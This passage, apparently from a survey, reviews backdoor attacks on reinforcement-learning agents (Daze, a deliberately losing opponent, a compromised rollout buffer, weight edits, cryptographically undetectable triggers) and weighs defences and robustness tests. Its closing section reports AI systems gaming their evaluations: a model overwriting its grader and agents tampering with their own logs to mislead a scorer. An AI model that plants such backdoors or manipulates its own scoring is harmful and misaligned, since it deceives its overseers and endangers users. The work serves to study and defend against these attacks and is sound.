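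Checking the range of rewards is therefore not enough to stop a backdoor, but comparing the records with the learner's own log of commands would reveal Q-Incept's edits.

### Daze, a backdoor without access to rewards

Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, consider an attacker who supplies the simulator a developer uses to train a robot. Many simulators only receive actions and return states, while the developer's own code calculates the rewards. In that case, the attacker can't see or change the rewards and doesn't know what task the robot is learning.

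The Daze attack works because acting at random is a bad strategy in almost any task. The simulator occasionally shows the trigger. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator removes the trigger and lets the agent continue normally. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for a while. The physics stays the same, and every reward is correct for what actually happened. As in action poisoning, the environment may execute a different action from the one the agent chose.

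Suppose the target action at the junction is "go". When the cart sees the sticker and chooses to go, the sticker disappears, and the cart chooses again and earns 0.5 on average. When it chooses to wait, the simulator picks an action at random, and the cart earns −0.75 on average. The cart learns that going is better by 1.25 whenever there is a sticker. It has never experienced the result of acting on that preference at a blocked junction, because the simulator never carried out its choice to go when the sticker was present.

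Rathbun and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator always takes the target action when it sees the trigger, and is also optimal in the original environment. The proofs assume that random behaviour is never part of an optimal policy, and that triggered and "dazed" states look different from all ordinary ones. The first assumption can fail in places, for example where two paths to a goal are equally short. The researchers expect the result to still hold if random actions do harm soon afterwards.

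The theorems do not guarantee that a learning algorithm will find an optimal policy, so the experiments matter. With Daze's trigger on 1 per cent of steps, PPO agents on three MuJoCo tasks took the target action in 92 to 99 per cent of triggered states. On four Atari games, with the trigger on 0.3 per cent of steps, they did so in 97 to 100 per cent. SleeperNets reached 100 per cent on the same games, but with unrestricted control of the rewards. Daze's success rate was lower against DQN on Breakout, at 74 per cent, and on Hopper it was only 25 to 40 per cent when the periods of random action were very short.

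Without the trigger, poisoned agents performed close to normal. On HalfCheetah they earned 1628, compared with 1736 for unpoisoned agents, a difference of about one standard deviation. On Frogger they scored higher than unpoisoned agents, perhaps because the random actions worked like the action-robust training of Tessler and colleagues.

On the MuJoCo tasks, Daze did far better than TrojDRL and SleeperNets, whose success rates ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. But Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt both attacks to continuous actions, so the comparison may partly reflect the adaptation. The trigger on these tasks was also artificial, an extra number attached to the observation. The 1 per cent doesn't include all of the tampering, since HalfCheetah agents executed random actions in a further 2 per cent of their training steps.

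Developers often vary a simulator's images and disturb the agent's actions to prepare a policy for the real world. An attacker could hide the Daze attack among these variations. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the developer can inspect, although inspection may miss a well-hidden attack.

### An opponent that loses on purpose

An attacker with even less access can influence training by supplying another agent. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026) study a developer who downloads a ready-made opponent and trains a policy against it in two-player games. The opponent makes only legal moves. Occasionally it does nothing for four steps, which is the trigger. If the learner responds with the actions the attacker wants, the opponent starts playing to lose, so the learner earns more reward without the attacker falsifying it.

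When the trigger had a 3 per cent chance of starting during training, the learner later responded to 31 to 91 per cent of triggers, depending on the game, the algorithm and the network. Policies with an LSTM were more susceptible than those without one in all six comparisons. Memory made agents more robust to false observations in ATLA, but here it also helps them connect a response with a later reward.

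The worst case was a PPO agent with an LSTM in the game Boxing. Its score fell from 82.6 to 67.9 when its opponent spent 10 per cent of the game on the trigger, and to 13.1 when the opponent spent 30 per cent.

Liu and colleagues describe the attack as stealthy because the training curves look normal, but some of their results weaken that claim. On Pong, a backdoored PPO agent without an LSTM scored 15.3 against an opponent that never used the trigger, compared with 18.9 after clean training. A developer who had a clean agent for comparison might notice the drop.

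### Triggers in front of real robots

A trigger that works in a simulator may fail with a real camera because the angle and lighting vary. Rathbun and colleagues trained two robots under Daze in simulation and tested them in the real world. The first had to cross an intersection without hitting another robot, and the second had to carry a ball on a plate to a table. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling. When the foam was in view, the first robot drove forward into the robot it was supposed to avoid, and the second turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball.

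The only evidence from the physical robots is videos and the speeds recorded in a few runs. The paper lists success rates of 92 and 93 per cent for these tasks under the heading "Real World", but Rathbun and colleagues measured these rates in simulation. The test on physical robots shows that a backdoor can carry over to them, but not how reliably.

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, did measure success on a physical robot. Their TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, navigated with a camera and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with a laser. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor, which only the camera could see. Their attack, DGBA, uses a diffusion model to vary the patch during training, so that the policy learns to react to a family of patterns. The figures are for PPO policies with 5 per cent of the training steps poisoned:

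| Attack | Reached the goal, no patch | Target behaviour, patch present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% |

BadRL is a variant that poisons only the most influential steps. All three older attacks did much worse here than they usually do in simulation. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the LiDAR readings, which the attacker cannot control, so the same patch never appears with exactly the same observation twice. When they replaced the varied patches with one fixed patch, DGBA's success fell to 43.4 per cent. But they did not test a robot without LiDAR, so changes in the camera image may explain part of the drop.

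The comparison also favours DGBA. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can only insert patches into a small part of the training data, but their method adds a term to the training objective that pushes the policy directly towards the target behaviour. Adding this term requires control of the training code.

Even so, the result shows that adding a sensor may not prevent an attack. A second sensor can expose a false camera image if the system compares the two sensors' readings. Here a single compromised policy received both signals, and it still responded to the patch when the LiDAR readings were correct.

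### Compromised software and altered weights

Developers rarely write all of their training software themselves. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks on the software and models that developers download, and tests both on six Atari games.

The first, TrojanentRL, is hidden in the rollout buffer, the component that stores the agent's recent experience for the learning algorithm. A compromised buffer can alter observations and rewards without changes to the rest of the code. In three of the games, the policy took the target action in 97 to 100 per cent of triggered steps. In the other three, it did so in less than a third, but the trigger still lowered the score by between 41 and 78 per cent.

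Because the fault is in the software, retraining with the same component plants the backdoor again. Vyas and colleagues conclude that the attack withstands every defence based on retraining. Their conclusion assumes that the defender keeps using the compromised buffer, and it would not hold if the defender retrained with a clean copy.

The second attack, InfrectroRL, changes the weights of a trained policy and needs no training data. It reserves one neuron in each layer for the trigger. When the trigger appears, these neurons pass on a signal that grows as it moves through the network and forces the policy to take the target action. Otherwise they stay inactive, and the policy behaves like the original with those neurons removed.

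InfrectroRL succeeded in more than 99 per cent of triggered steps in every game. Without the trigger, the policies kept 85 to 100 per cent of their normal score, so losing a few neurons noticeably reduced performance in some games. Vyas and colleagues derive an upper limit on this drop in score for networks with one hidden layer. The limit grows with the size of the weights that the attack replaces.

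Checking every observation, action and reward from training would not reveal this attack, because the training was clean. Detecting it requires comparing the deployed weights with those that training produced.

### Failure in one chosen state, without a trigger

An attacker may not need a trigger if the failure is confined to a rare situation. Suppose the cart serves 1,000 junctions, visits each equally often and can tell them apart. Poisoned training teaches it to go every time at one of them. Its average at that junction falls from 0.5 to −1.5, but its overall average falls by 2/1,000, to 0.498. A test on randomly chosen trips would hardly show the difference.

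If the cart stores its values in a table, the attacker has to corrupt records from that junction. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so training on one observation also changes what the policy does in other states. Foley, Fowl and colleagues (2022) exploited this in *Execute Order 66* by making small changes to a fraction of the training observations, so that the resulting updates pushed the network towards the wrong action in a chosen target state. The attack requires no control over the rewards or the policy, and it worked in two Atari games.

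A failure that occurs in a particular target state is easier to reproduce than a backdoor triggered by a pattern, because a tester only has to put the policy in that state and doesn't need to guess the pattern. But the tester must know which state to try. Defences that remove unusual patterns from observations can't help either, because the observation that causes the failure is genuine.

### Removing or blocking a backdoor

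Some defences remove the trigger before the policy sees it. State sanitisation, which Bharti, Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2022, learns what normal observations look like from clean examples and filters out everything else. In a 2025 paper, Rathbun and colleagues tested it on Q*bert against the Q-Incept attack. It reduced the attack's success rate to 18 per cent while the agent kept a high score. But the filter left a trace of the trigger in the image. When they trained the policy to react to that trace instead, no setting of the filter both stopped the attack and preserved the agent's score.

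Other defences, such as BIRD and SHINE, which were designed for reinforcement learning, retrain the policy to suppress the backdoor. In tests by Vyas and colleagues, SHINE restored a Pong agent with a TrojDRL backdoor to a score of 20.9 out of 21, and BIRD restored one to 20.0. Against InfrectroRL, the agent scored −20.4 with SHINE and −19.9 with BIRD, close to the worst possible score. Ordinary further training can also fail to remove a backdoor. Liu and colleagues trained a backdoored agent for another 128,000 steps against normal opponents, and its response to the trigger fell only from 83.2 to 69.5 per cent.

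*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that needs neither the policy's weights nor clean data. The defence searches a simulator for inputs that make the policy fail, using Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that tries many sequences of moves and concentrates on the most promising. For backdoors like the one in the two-player games, it looks for sequences of an opponent's actions that lower the policy's reward. If one of the triggers it has found appears after deployment, it simulates several alternatives to the policy's action and takes the best.

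The table shows the share of searches that found at least one trigger within 1,000 episodes. PolicyCleanse is an earlier method that trains a second policy to search for triggers. The network tasks simulate mobile phone base stations, and their backdoors vary in how readily they respond to their triggers.

| Task | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, race against an opponent | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
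| Ant, race against an opponent | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Network, responsive backdoor | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network, moderately responsive | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network, rarely responsive | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The search reported no triggers in clean policies. It works best when the backdoor is easy to activate, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss rare triggers. It also detects triggers only by the harm they cause, so the defender needs a reward or rule that can detect that harm.

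Blocking the triggers raised the Humanoid agent's win rate under attack from 34.7 to 53.3 per cent. A clean agent won 47.0 per cent, so part of the improvement must come from the extra planning rather than from blocking the backdoor. PolicyCleanse did better on Ant, with a win rate of 40.3 per cent compared with 31.3 for Plan2Cleanse. Planning also takes time, because each corrected action on these tasks requires about 2,000 simulated steps.

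Chen and colleagues also compared defences against visible triggers in two Atari games:

| Defence | What it requires | Pong, trigger | Pong, no trigger | Breakout, trigger | Breakout, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.033 | 1.000 | 16.25 | 22.93 |
| State sanitisation | clean data | 0.973 | 0.973 | 21.46 | 21.46 |
| BIRD | weights, clean data | 0.960 | 0.960 | 19.90 | 19.90 |
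| Neural Cleanse | weights, clean data | −0.037 | 0.867 | 6.45 | 8.22 |
| Plan2Cleanse | simulator | 0.950 | 1.000 | 20.50 | 22.93 |

Neural Cleanse, a defence from research on image classifiers, lowered the Breakout agent's score more than the backdoor did. Three of the defences recovered most of the lost score. The scores and standard deviations for state sanitisation and BIRD are identical with and without the trigger, so one set of measurements may have been used for both conditions. Chen and colleagues left SHINE out because they could not reproduce its published results, even with the original code and help from its lead author.

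Each of these requirements can fail. A developer who trained in a malicious simulator has no clean data from it, although a real robot could supply some. A search for triggers in the same simulator could also mislead. When Daze shows its trigger, taking the target action is harmless, so the reward does not drop. To reveal the harm, the defender would have to add candidate triggers to the observations after the simulator outputs them, so that the simulator carries out the target action.

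## What a test that perturbs only inputs can and cannot detect

An input-perturbation test alters the observations of a frozen policy and measures how much performance the policy loses. It requires only the finished policy and somewhere to run it, so it is easy to apply, and a developer may be tempted to read a small loss as proof that the whole system is robust. The argument against that reading has four premises:

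1. The policy is frozen, so the test never exercises the reward channel or the learning process.
2. The test assumes that the environment executes the actions the policy chooses.
3. The test searches a limited set of changes to ordinary observations.
4. The test measures loss relative to the policy's own clean score, which may come from a corrupted reward.

Passing the test therefore does not show that the system is robust. Each premise describes a different way the test can miss a fault, so refuting one does not refute the others.

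### The cart that ignores its sensor

The cart trained with a faulty scoring program learned to go at every junction. It does not use its sensor, so false readings cannot change what it does. The table compares its policy with two others when one reading in ten is wrong at random. The reported averages come from the faulty program, which scores 90 per cent of collisions as +1.

| Policy | True average, clean | True average, perturbed | True loss | Reported average, clean | Reported average, perturbed | Reported loss |
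|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go when clear, wait when blocked | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| Always wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always go | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

A test that ranks policies by how much score they lose under perturbation places the cart that always goes, and so crashes at every blocked junction, above the good cart. Dividing the perturbed score by the clean score gives the same ranking, with 0.5 for the good cart and a perfect 1 for the dangerous one. Neither measure distinguishes a cart that always crashes from one that never moves.

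This reversal occurs even when the test uses the true rewards. Using the training reward makes the result more misleading, because the faulty program also hides most of the good cart's collisions and reduces that cart's measured loss from 0.25 to 0.025. In the developer's results, the wrong cart then has both the highest score and no loss.

### Scoring the test with an independent reward

One objection is that a tester could score the test with something other than the training reward, such as a bumper switch. The cart that always goes would hit something on half its trips, so ten trips with a working sensor would have a 99.9 per cent chance of revealing the problem. The objection is strong because a corrupted reward does its damage by changing behaviour, which a tester can observe without knowing how it arose.

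In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) scored simulated agents by counting a driving agent's collisions with walls and a humanoid robot's falls, regardless of the reward the agents earned.

The tester still has to check the score on unperturbed inputs. If an adversary may flip every reading, the good cart averages −2 and the cart that always goes averages −1.5, so the wrong cart scores higher under attack even when measured by the true reward.

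Rare failures are harder to find. Uesato and colleagues point out that establishing a failure rate below ε by random testing takes at least 1/ε episodes. For example, if one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of good driving, a car manufacturer has to test for at least that distance. One of their humanoid agents fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A random test would need more than 300,000 episodes to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the agent fall at least once, which is more episodes than it was trained on.

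Testing with an independent reward also evaluates only the finished policy, not the process that produced it. If the scoring program misreports just under 80 per cent of collisions during training, the cart still learns to drive well and would pass. The finished policy doesn't show how close training came to failing, which matters if the developer intends to train again. Some tasks also lack an independent measure like the cart's bumper switch. OpenAI's A/B tests of its sycophantic model, for example, shared the error in its training reward.

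### Faults after the policy has chosen

A test that perturbs only observations can miss a backdoor triggered by changes in the system's dynamics. Wei, Han and colleagues (2025) designed such a backdoor in *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers*. The attacker publishes a policy that performs well, and later activates its harmful behaviour by slightly disturbing the dynamics, for example through the signals to a motor. The policy's own observations stay correct, and "observation-based" in the title refers to what the attacker sees when deciding whether to interfere.

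The attacker's policy must earn more than a fraction 1 − ε of the best possible return in the undisturbed environment, so that it passes testing. The disturbance must change the probability of each transition by at most d, so that it is hard to notice. An algorithm trains the policy and the trigger together. While the policy's ordinary return is high enough, both learn to increase the attacker's reward. When that return drops too low, the policy trains on the ordinary task until the return recovers.

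The small allowance ε lets the attacker choose among nearly equal policies. For instance, if two routes to a goal are about equally good, the attacker can supply a policy that takes the one along a ledge, where a slight pull on a motor is enough to cause a fall. Testing with false observations might never reveal that weakness.

A false observation can have the same effect as a faulty motor. For the good cart, a flipped reading and a flipped command both make it go at a blocked junction or wait at a clear one, so testing the sensor also measures the harm a faulty motor would do.

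The condition for this to work in general follows from the definitions. Let F(ã | a) be the probability that the motor turns command a into action ã. An adversary that shows each permitted false state ŝ with probability w(ŝ) reproduces the fault in state s if, for every action ã,

Σ w(ŝ) · π(ã | ŝ) = Σ π(a | s) · F(ã | a)

The left side sums over the false states in B(s), and the right side over the commands a. Each side gives the probability that the environment executes ã. The reward and the next state depend only on the true state and the executed action, so if the two sides are equal, the two disturbances have identical effects. For a deterministic policy and a fixed fault, the condition is that some permitted observation makes the policy choose the action that the faulty motor would execute. The policy must also have no memory, because a remembered false observation could affect later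 choices.

The condition fails for a policy that ignores its observations. The cart that always waits has a loss of 0 on the test, but a bad motor can still drive it into a blocked junction. The condition also fails for any policy whose actions are certified not to change within the perturbation set, because no observation in that set can reproduce the effect of a motor fault. The better a policy does on the observation test, the fewer motor faults the test covers. A motor can also push harder than the policy would ever command, which no observation can reproduce.

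This matters more in some tasks than in others. In Erdem and Üre's experiments, agents trained against false observations often performed well under action attacks, though those attacks were mostly weak.

### Triggers that random trials miss

The limits of the search matter most for backdoors. Suppose an attacker has trained the cart to go whenever 16 yes-or-no features of the scene take a particular combination of values, such as a van parked on the left, a wet road and no pedestrians. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations. If the tester picks them at random, the chance of finding the trigger in 1,000 trials is

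1 − (1 − 1/65,536)^1000 ≈ 1.5%

A 95 per cent chance would take about 196,000 trials.

Even if a trial happens to produce an extra collision, the tester may not notice it. One extra collision in 1,000 trips lowers the average reward by only 0.004. If the test also flips one sensor reading in ten, the good cart already has about 50 collisions in 1,000 trips, so one more would not stand out.

Every feature of this trigger is ordinary, and only the combination is rare. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) calls such patterns in-distribution triggers. A filter that detects strange objects will miss them. A conventional perturbation set may not contain the trigger either, since changing each pixel by 1/255 cannot add a parked van to the image. The clean score does not reveal the backdoor, since the poisoned agents of Rathbun and colleagues performed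 close to normal when the trigger was absent.

### What guided search adds

If each correct feature slightly increases the cart's tendency to go, a tester can start from any input, change one feature at a time and keep the changes that increase the response. This finds the combination in 17 trials. The 1.5 per cent figure applies to picking inputs at random, which is therefore a weak test.

Uesato and colleagues measured how much guidance can help with ordinary failures. They trained a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions of an episode. The final agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learned from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. The search then drew many starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table shows the median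 over five agents of the average number of episodes before a failure:

| Task | Random testing | Guided search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The method assumes that the final agent's failures are related to those of its earlier versions, and Uesato and colleagues say the method is insufficient if they are not. A backdoor breaks this assumption if its trigger never occurs in the episodes used to train the predictor.

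Guided search can find backdoors too. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) trained an opponent to make a frozen agent lose reward in two-player games. The opponent acts for 10 or 40 steps, depending on the game, and then stands still for 50 steps while the algorithm records whether the agent collapses. A single search often failed, and in the hardest cases only 11.6 per cent of random starting points led to a trigger. The researchers repeated the search from many starting points and correctly classified every agent they tested, 50 with a backdoor and 50 without for each game and type of agent.

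The triggers they found often differed from the ones the attacker had planted. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can happen in image classifiers. Training on a trigger teaches the network to associate a whole region of its internal representation with the attacker's answer, and many different images lead into that region. Ordinary PGD aimed at the attacker's answer found such alternative triggers, so an input-perturbation test can expose a backdoor without guessing the original pattern. But clean classifiers also have adversarial examples, so finding one does not prove that there is a backdoor. After several defences had reduced the original trigger's success to chance level, alternative triggers still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

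All of these searches depend on a response that grows as the input gets closer to a trigger. If the cart reacts only when all 16 features are right, getting 15 right produces the same response as getting none right, and even a tester who never repeats a combination needs about 32,800 trials on average to find the trigger.

Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, tested backdoors of this all-or-nothing kind. They attached a separate harmful policy to a normal one, with a rule that switches to the harmful policy when the trigger appears. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored step a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance. PolicyCleanse had an AUROC of 0.718 on backdoors that the policy had learned in training. On the attached ones, its AUROC was 0.503, and that of a black-box version of Neural Cleanse was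 0.500.

Guo and Huang say the failure happens because these backdoors bypass the policy's learned parameters. This cannot fully explain why PolicyCleanse fails, since PolicyCleanse never uses those parameters. It more likely fails because its search has no partial response to guide it.

Their own detector scored 0.868 on attached backdoors with visual triggers and 0.878 on those activated by an opponent's moves. It fits a statistical model to 20,000 episodes from a clean environment, then flags steps after deployment where the agent's behaviour is unlike anything in those episodes. It works without knowing the trigger in advance because the attacker eventually has to show it, but this means it is a monitor for deployed agents rather than a test before release. Against Q-Incept, it caught only 75 to 80 per cent of backdoored steps and raised false alarms on about 10 per cent of normal ones.

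### A backdoor that querying cannot find

Better search algorithms will not always find a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient program can find by querying it.

Their simplest construction resembles the 16-feature trigger. The attacker divides the numbers that make up an input into n groups and chooses a secret bit for each group. The bit determines whether the group must contain an odd or even number of non-negative numbers, and the backdoor opens if every group meets its condition. Any given input meets all n conditions with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which for n = 16 is again 1 in 65,536. The attacker, who knows the bits, can open the backdoor from any input by reversing the sign of at most one number per group.

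Each extra group doubles the work of a random search but requires the attacker to make at most one more change. With 128 groups, a tester who made a billion random queries a second for ten billion years would have about one chance in a trillion of succeeding.

This version has a flaw, since anyone who reads the network's weights can learn the secret bits. The main construction replaces them with a digital signature, the method that software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. A secret key creates signatures, and a public key can check them but not create them. The altered network contains only the public key. It treats its input as a message w, a bit y and a possible signature σ, and computes

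h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

where h is the original classifier. To obtain the answer they want, the attacker sets y and signs the message, which changes at most n + 1 bits of the input if signatures are n bits long.

The two networks give different answers only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who found such an input without the secret key would have forged a signature. By assumption, no efficient program can do that except with negligible probability, however cleverly it chooses its queries. Even someone who has the altered network's complete code, but not the key, cannot feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor, although they might notice the part that checks signatures.

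The alternative triggers of Abad and colleagues do not contradict this. They exist because ordinary backdoor training does not prevent other inputs from having the same effect as the original trigger, but the security of a signature scheme rules out finding such a substitute.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Secure signature schemes exist. Most cryptographers accept this, but nobody has proved it.
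- The tester's computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the signature length.
- The input has room for a signature in places where changes attract no attention, such as the lowest-order digits of its numbers.
- The attacker supplies the finished model. Poisoning a few training records would not be enough.

It also concerns classifiers and other models that turn one input into one output, and the proof does not deal with reinforcement learning. The argument does extend partly to reinforcement learning, because a memoryless policy also turns one input into one output. An attacker who supplies such a policy could add the same signature check, and a tester who could open the backdoor by choosing observations would again have forged a signature.

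The remaining obstacles are practical. In a physical system, the signature has to pass through a camera, and one wrong bit would make it invalid. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can make the backdoor less fragile, but nobody has shown that this works on a robot. The constructions are even further from applying to agents that plan over many steps and call software tools. *LoRo-Mark* (2026), which adapts the idea of a secret key to watermarking such agents, found that it could not reuse the classifier constructions directly. The closest result for policies, from Vyas and colleagues, limits how much an altered policy's ordinary return can change, which is a much weaker guarantee than hiding the trigger from every efficient search.

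Inspecting the weights can also fail to reveal a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer of random features. Under further assumptions about hard mathematical problems, a tester cannot detect these backdoors even with all the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to modern networks, but its formal proof covers only an idealised setting.

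Since detection can fail, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest making the backdoor harmless without finding it. Their method runs the model on many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and averages the outputs, which cancels the effect of a trigger much smaller than the noise. More noise stops larger triggers but makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a trigger that exceeds it.

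### Training against perturbations

Adversarial training might remove a backdoor even if nobody detects it, since it teaches a model to give the same answer when its input changes. Gao, Wu and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with poisoned training data in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022). The result depended on whether the perturbations in training resembled the trigger.

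When the trigger was a small patch, training against L∞ perturbations of up to 12/255 strengthened the backdoor, and the trigger worked every time. Its success rate fell close to zero only at 16/255, where accuracy on clean images had dropped to about 70 per cent. Training against perturbations that shift pixels to new positions reduced the patch's success rate from 100 to 3 per cent while keeping accuracy at 84 per cent. When the trigger was a faint pattern blended over the whole image, training against L∞ perturbations worked well, but training against shifted pixels did not.

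Combining both kinds lowered the average success rate of seven attacks on a standard image set from 97.2 to 2.4 per cent, but accuracy also fell, from 94.4 to 81.6 per cent. On a harder set with 100 classes, one blended trigger still worked 23 per cent of the time.

The objection is therefore partly right about common backdoors, at least in image classifiers. But it is an argument for a training method, not for testing a policy that somebody else has already trained. Retraining such a policy may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can rebuild any neural network so that further training by gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

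### What the test does establish

If a small change to the observations makes the policy lose true reward, the test has shown that a weakness exists, however good the rest of the system is. The test also produces the input that causes the failure, which the developer can study and use in training. A passed test is not conclusive evidence that the policy has no such weakness.

The meaning of a pass depends on how the test searches for harmful perturbations. If 1,000 independent random perturbations cause no failures, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that perturbations from the same distribution cause failures less than 0.3 per cent of the time. This bound is useful for sensor noise but does not apply to an attacker. A pass against a learned adversary shows only that this adversary found no perturbation that caused a failure. A certificate is stronger because it covers every observation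 in its set, including any trigger, without anyone having to find the trigger.

Checks on rewards and actions cannot replace a test that perturbs inputs. Zhang and colleagues defeated a Pong agent by making faint changes to the image. The agent had learned from correct rewards, and the game executed every action it chose, so an audit of its training would have found nothing wrong.

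## What an evaluation of the whole pipeline requires

An input-perturbation test leaves out the reward channel, the learning process and the machinery that carries out the policy's actions. A full-pipeline evaluation covers these as well. The known ways for policies and their training to fail lead to seven requirements for the people who run one:

1. They state, for each stage, what a fault or an adversary may change.
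2. They perturb the policy's training as well as the finished policy.
3. They perturb the stages alone and in combination, with comparable budgets.
4. They use adversaries that adapt to the defence.
5. They measure the true reward outside the channel they are perturbing.
6. They use several seeds and strengths, and publish worst-case as well as average results.
7. They check where the simulator, the software libraries and the weights came from.

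### A threat model for each stage

A threat model describes what can go wrong or what an attacker can do. For each stage of the pipeline, it should specify the perturbation set, how often perturbations occur, and what the adversary knows. Without a threat model, readers cannot tell whether a passed test covers the fault they are worried about.

A threat model stated in physical units is easier to check against a real machine, because an engineer can measure whether the machine faces anything worse. For example, one set of disturbances that Chen and colleagues use for the one-legged Hopper robot includes a push of 119 newtons that lasts 80 milliseconds and comes every five seconds, and a delay of 8 or 16 milliseconds before the robot carries out a command.

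The threat model should also specify which parts of the pipeline are not perturbed. In the piano benchmark by Xu and colleagues, the observation perturbations alter the reported state of the hands and the piano but not the fingering targets, so a good score is not evidence that the agent would cope with false targets.

### Perturbing training as well as the finished policy

To test the reward channel, evaluators have to perturb the rewards during training and see what the policy learns.

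Evaluators should then test each policy twice, once with the disturbance and once without it. If a cart's motor reverses most commands, a policy that has adapted to it will do poorly once the motor is repaired.

### Joint perturbations and comparable budgets

Two faults can be harmless alone and ruin a policy together. Suppose that during the cart's training the sensor is wrong on one trip in ten, the motor flips one command in ten, and the scoring program reports 79 per cent of collisions as +1. An engineer then repairs everything and tests the cart. With enough training data, the results are:

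| Faults during training | Policy learned | True average after repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | Go when clear, wait when blocked | 0.5 |
| Sensor | Go when clear, wait when blocked | 0.5 |
| Motor | Go when clear, wait when blocked | 0.5 |
| Reward | Go when clear, wait when blocked | 0.5 |
| Sensor and motor | Go when clear, wait when blocked | 0.5 |
| Motor and reward | Go when clear, wait when blocked | 0.5 |
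| Sensor and reward | Always go | −1.5 |
| All three | Always go | −1.5 |

With the reward fault alone, going at a blocked junction appears to earn 5 · 0.79 − 4 = −0.05 on average, so the cart learns to wait. When the sensor is faulty too, one junction in ten that it reports as blocked is really clear, and going there earns 1. After a reading of "blocked", going therefore appears to earn

0.9 · (−0.05) + 0.1 · 1 = 0.055

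Waiting earns 0, so the cart learns to go every time. Testing one fault at a time would have revealed no problem.

Tests that perturb several stages at once need to control the total amount of perturbation, because adding a stage usually adds perturbation too. The trained cart averaged 0.05 when the sensor and the motor were each wrong on one trip in ten, compared with 0.25 when only one of them was. When each was wrong on one trip in twenty, which keeps the total budget the same as for a single fault, the average was 0.2625, slightly better than with a single fault. The extra harm in the first test therefore came from the larger number of errors, not from combining the stages.

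Both versions are worth running. Perturbing every stage at full strength tests whether the system survives simultaneous faults, while a shared budget tests whether combined perturbations do more harm than the same amount of perturbation at a single stage. The budget for all three stages can be measured by the share of steps perturbed, although this ignores the size of each perturbation.

Comparisons between training sets should also hold the amount of data constant. Zhou and colleagues trained two language models to use software tools, with training sets of equal size. One set contained perturbed observations and actions, and the other also contained misleading tool descriptions, which the benchmark calls "reward" perturbations. On tasks with misleading descriptions, the first model's accuracy was 23.0 per cent and the second's was 30.3 per cent, compared with 18.8 per cent after clean training.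 Extra data can't explain the difference between the two models, so training on perturbed observations and actions gave some protection against misleading descriptions, but less than training that also included such descriptions.

### Adversaries that adapt to the defence

Random noise is a weak test of robustness. Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary Hopper agent and found that random noise lowered its score by only 8 per cent, while their strongest attack lowered it by more than three quarters.

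If the system has a defence, the adversary has to take it into account. Wu and colleagues note that most defences target particular kinds of attack, and that a fixed defence can stop working as attacks change. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model that judged answers during training, and whose developers retrained it to reject the phrases that had fooled it. The average number of wrong answers it accepted in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and the collapses stopped. A new search then found other phrases that fooled the retrained judge between 8.75 and 31 per cent of the time, so the defence was much weaker than the earlier results suggested.

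### Keeping the score outside the agent's reach

In the example with three faults, the faulty scoring program gives an average score of ½ · 1 + ½ · (−0.05) = 0.475 to the cart that always goes. This is close to a good cart's 0.5, so an evaluation that relied on this program would miss the failure, but a bumper switch would reveal it.

The agent must also be unable to alter the score. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, a language model could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. By the end of training, 99.9 per cent of its attempts exploited this, and it solved only 1.2 per cent of the problems. Agents may also interfere with an evaluation after training. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some of OpenAI's agents tampered with logs of their own actions in July 2026 to mislead an automated scorer.

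*InfraDev* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, keeps agents from gaining anything by editing the tests. Before grading, it copies the agent's changes into a separate container (an isolated software environment) and restores the official tests.

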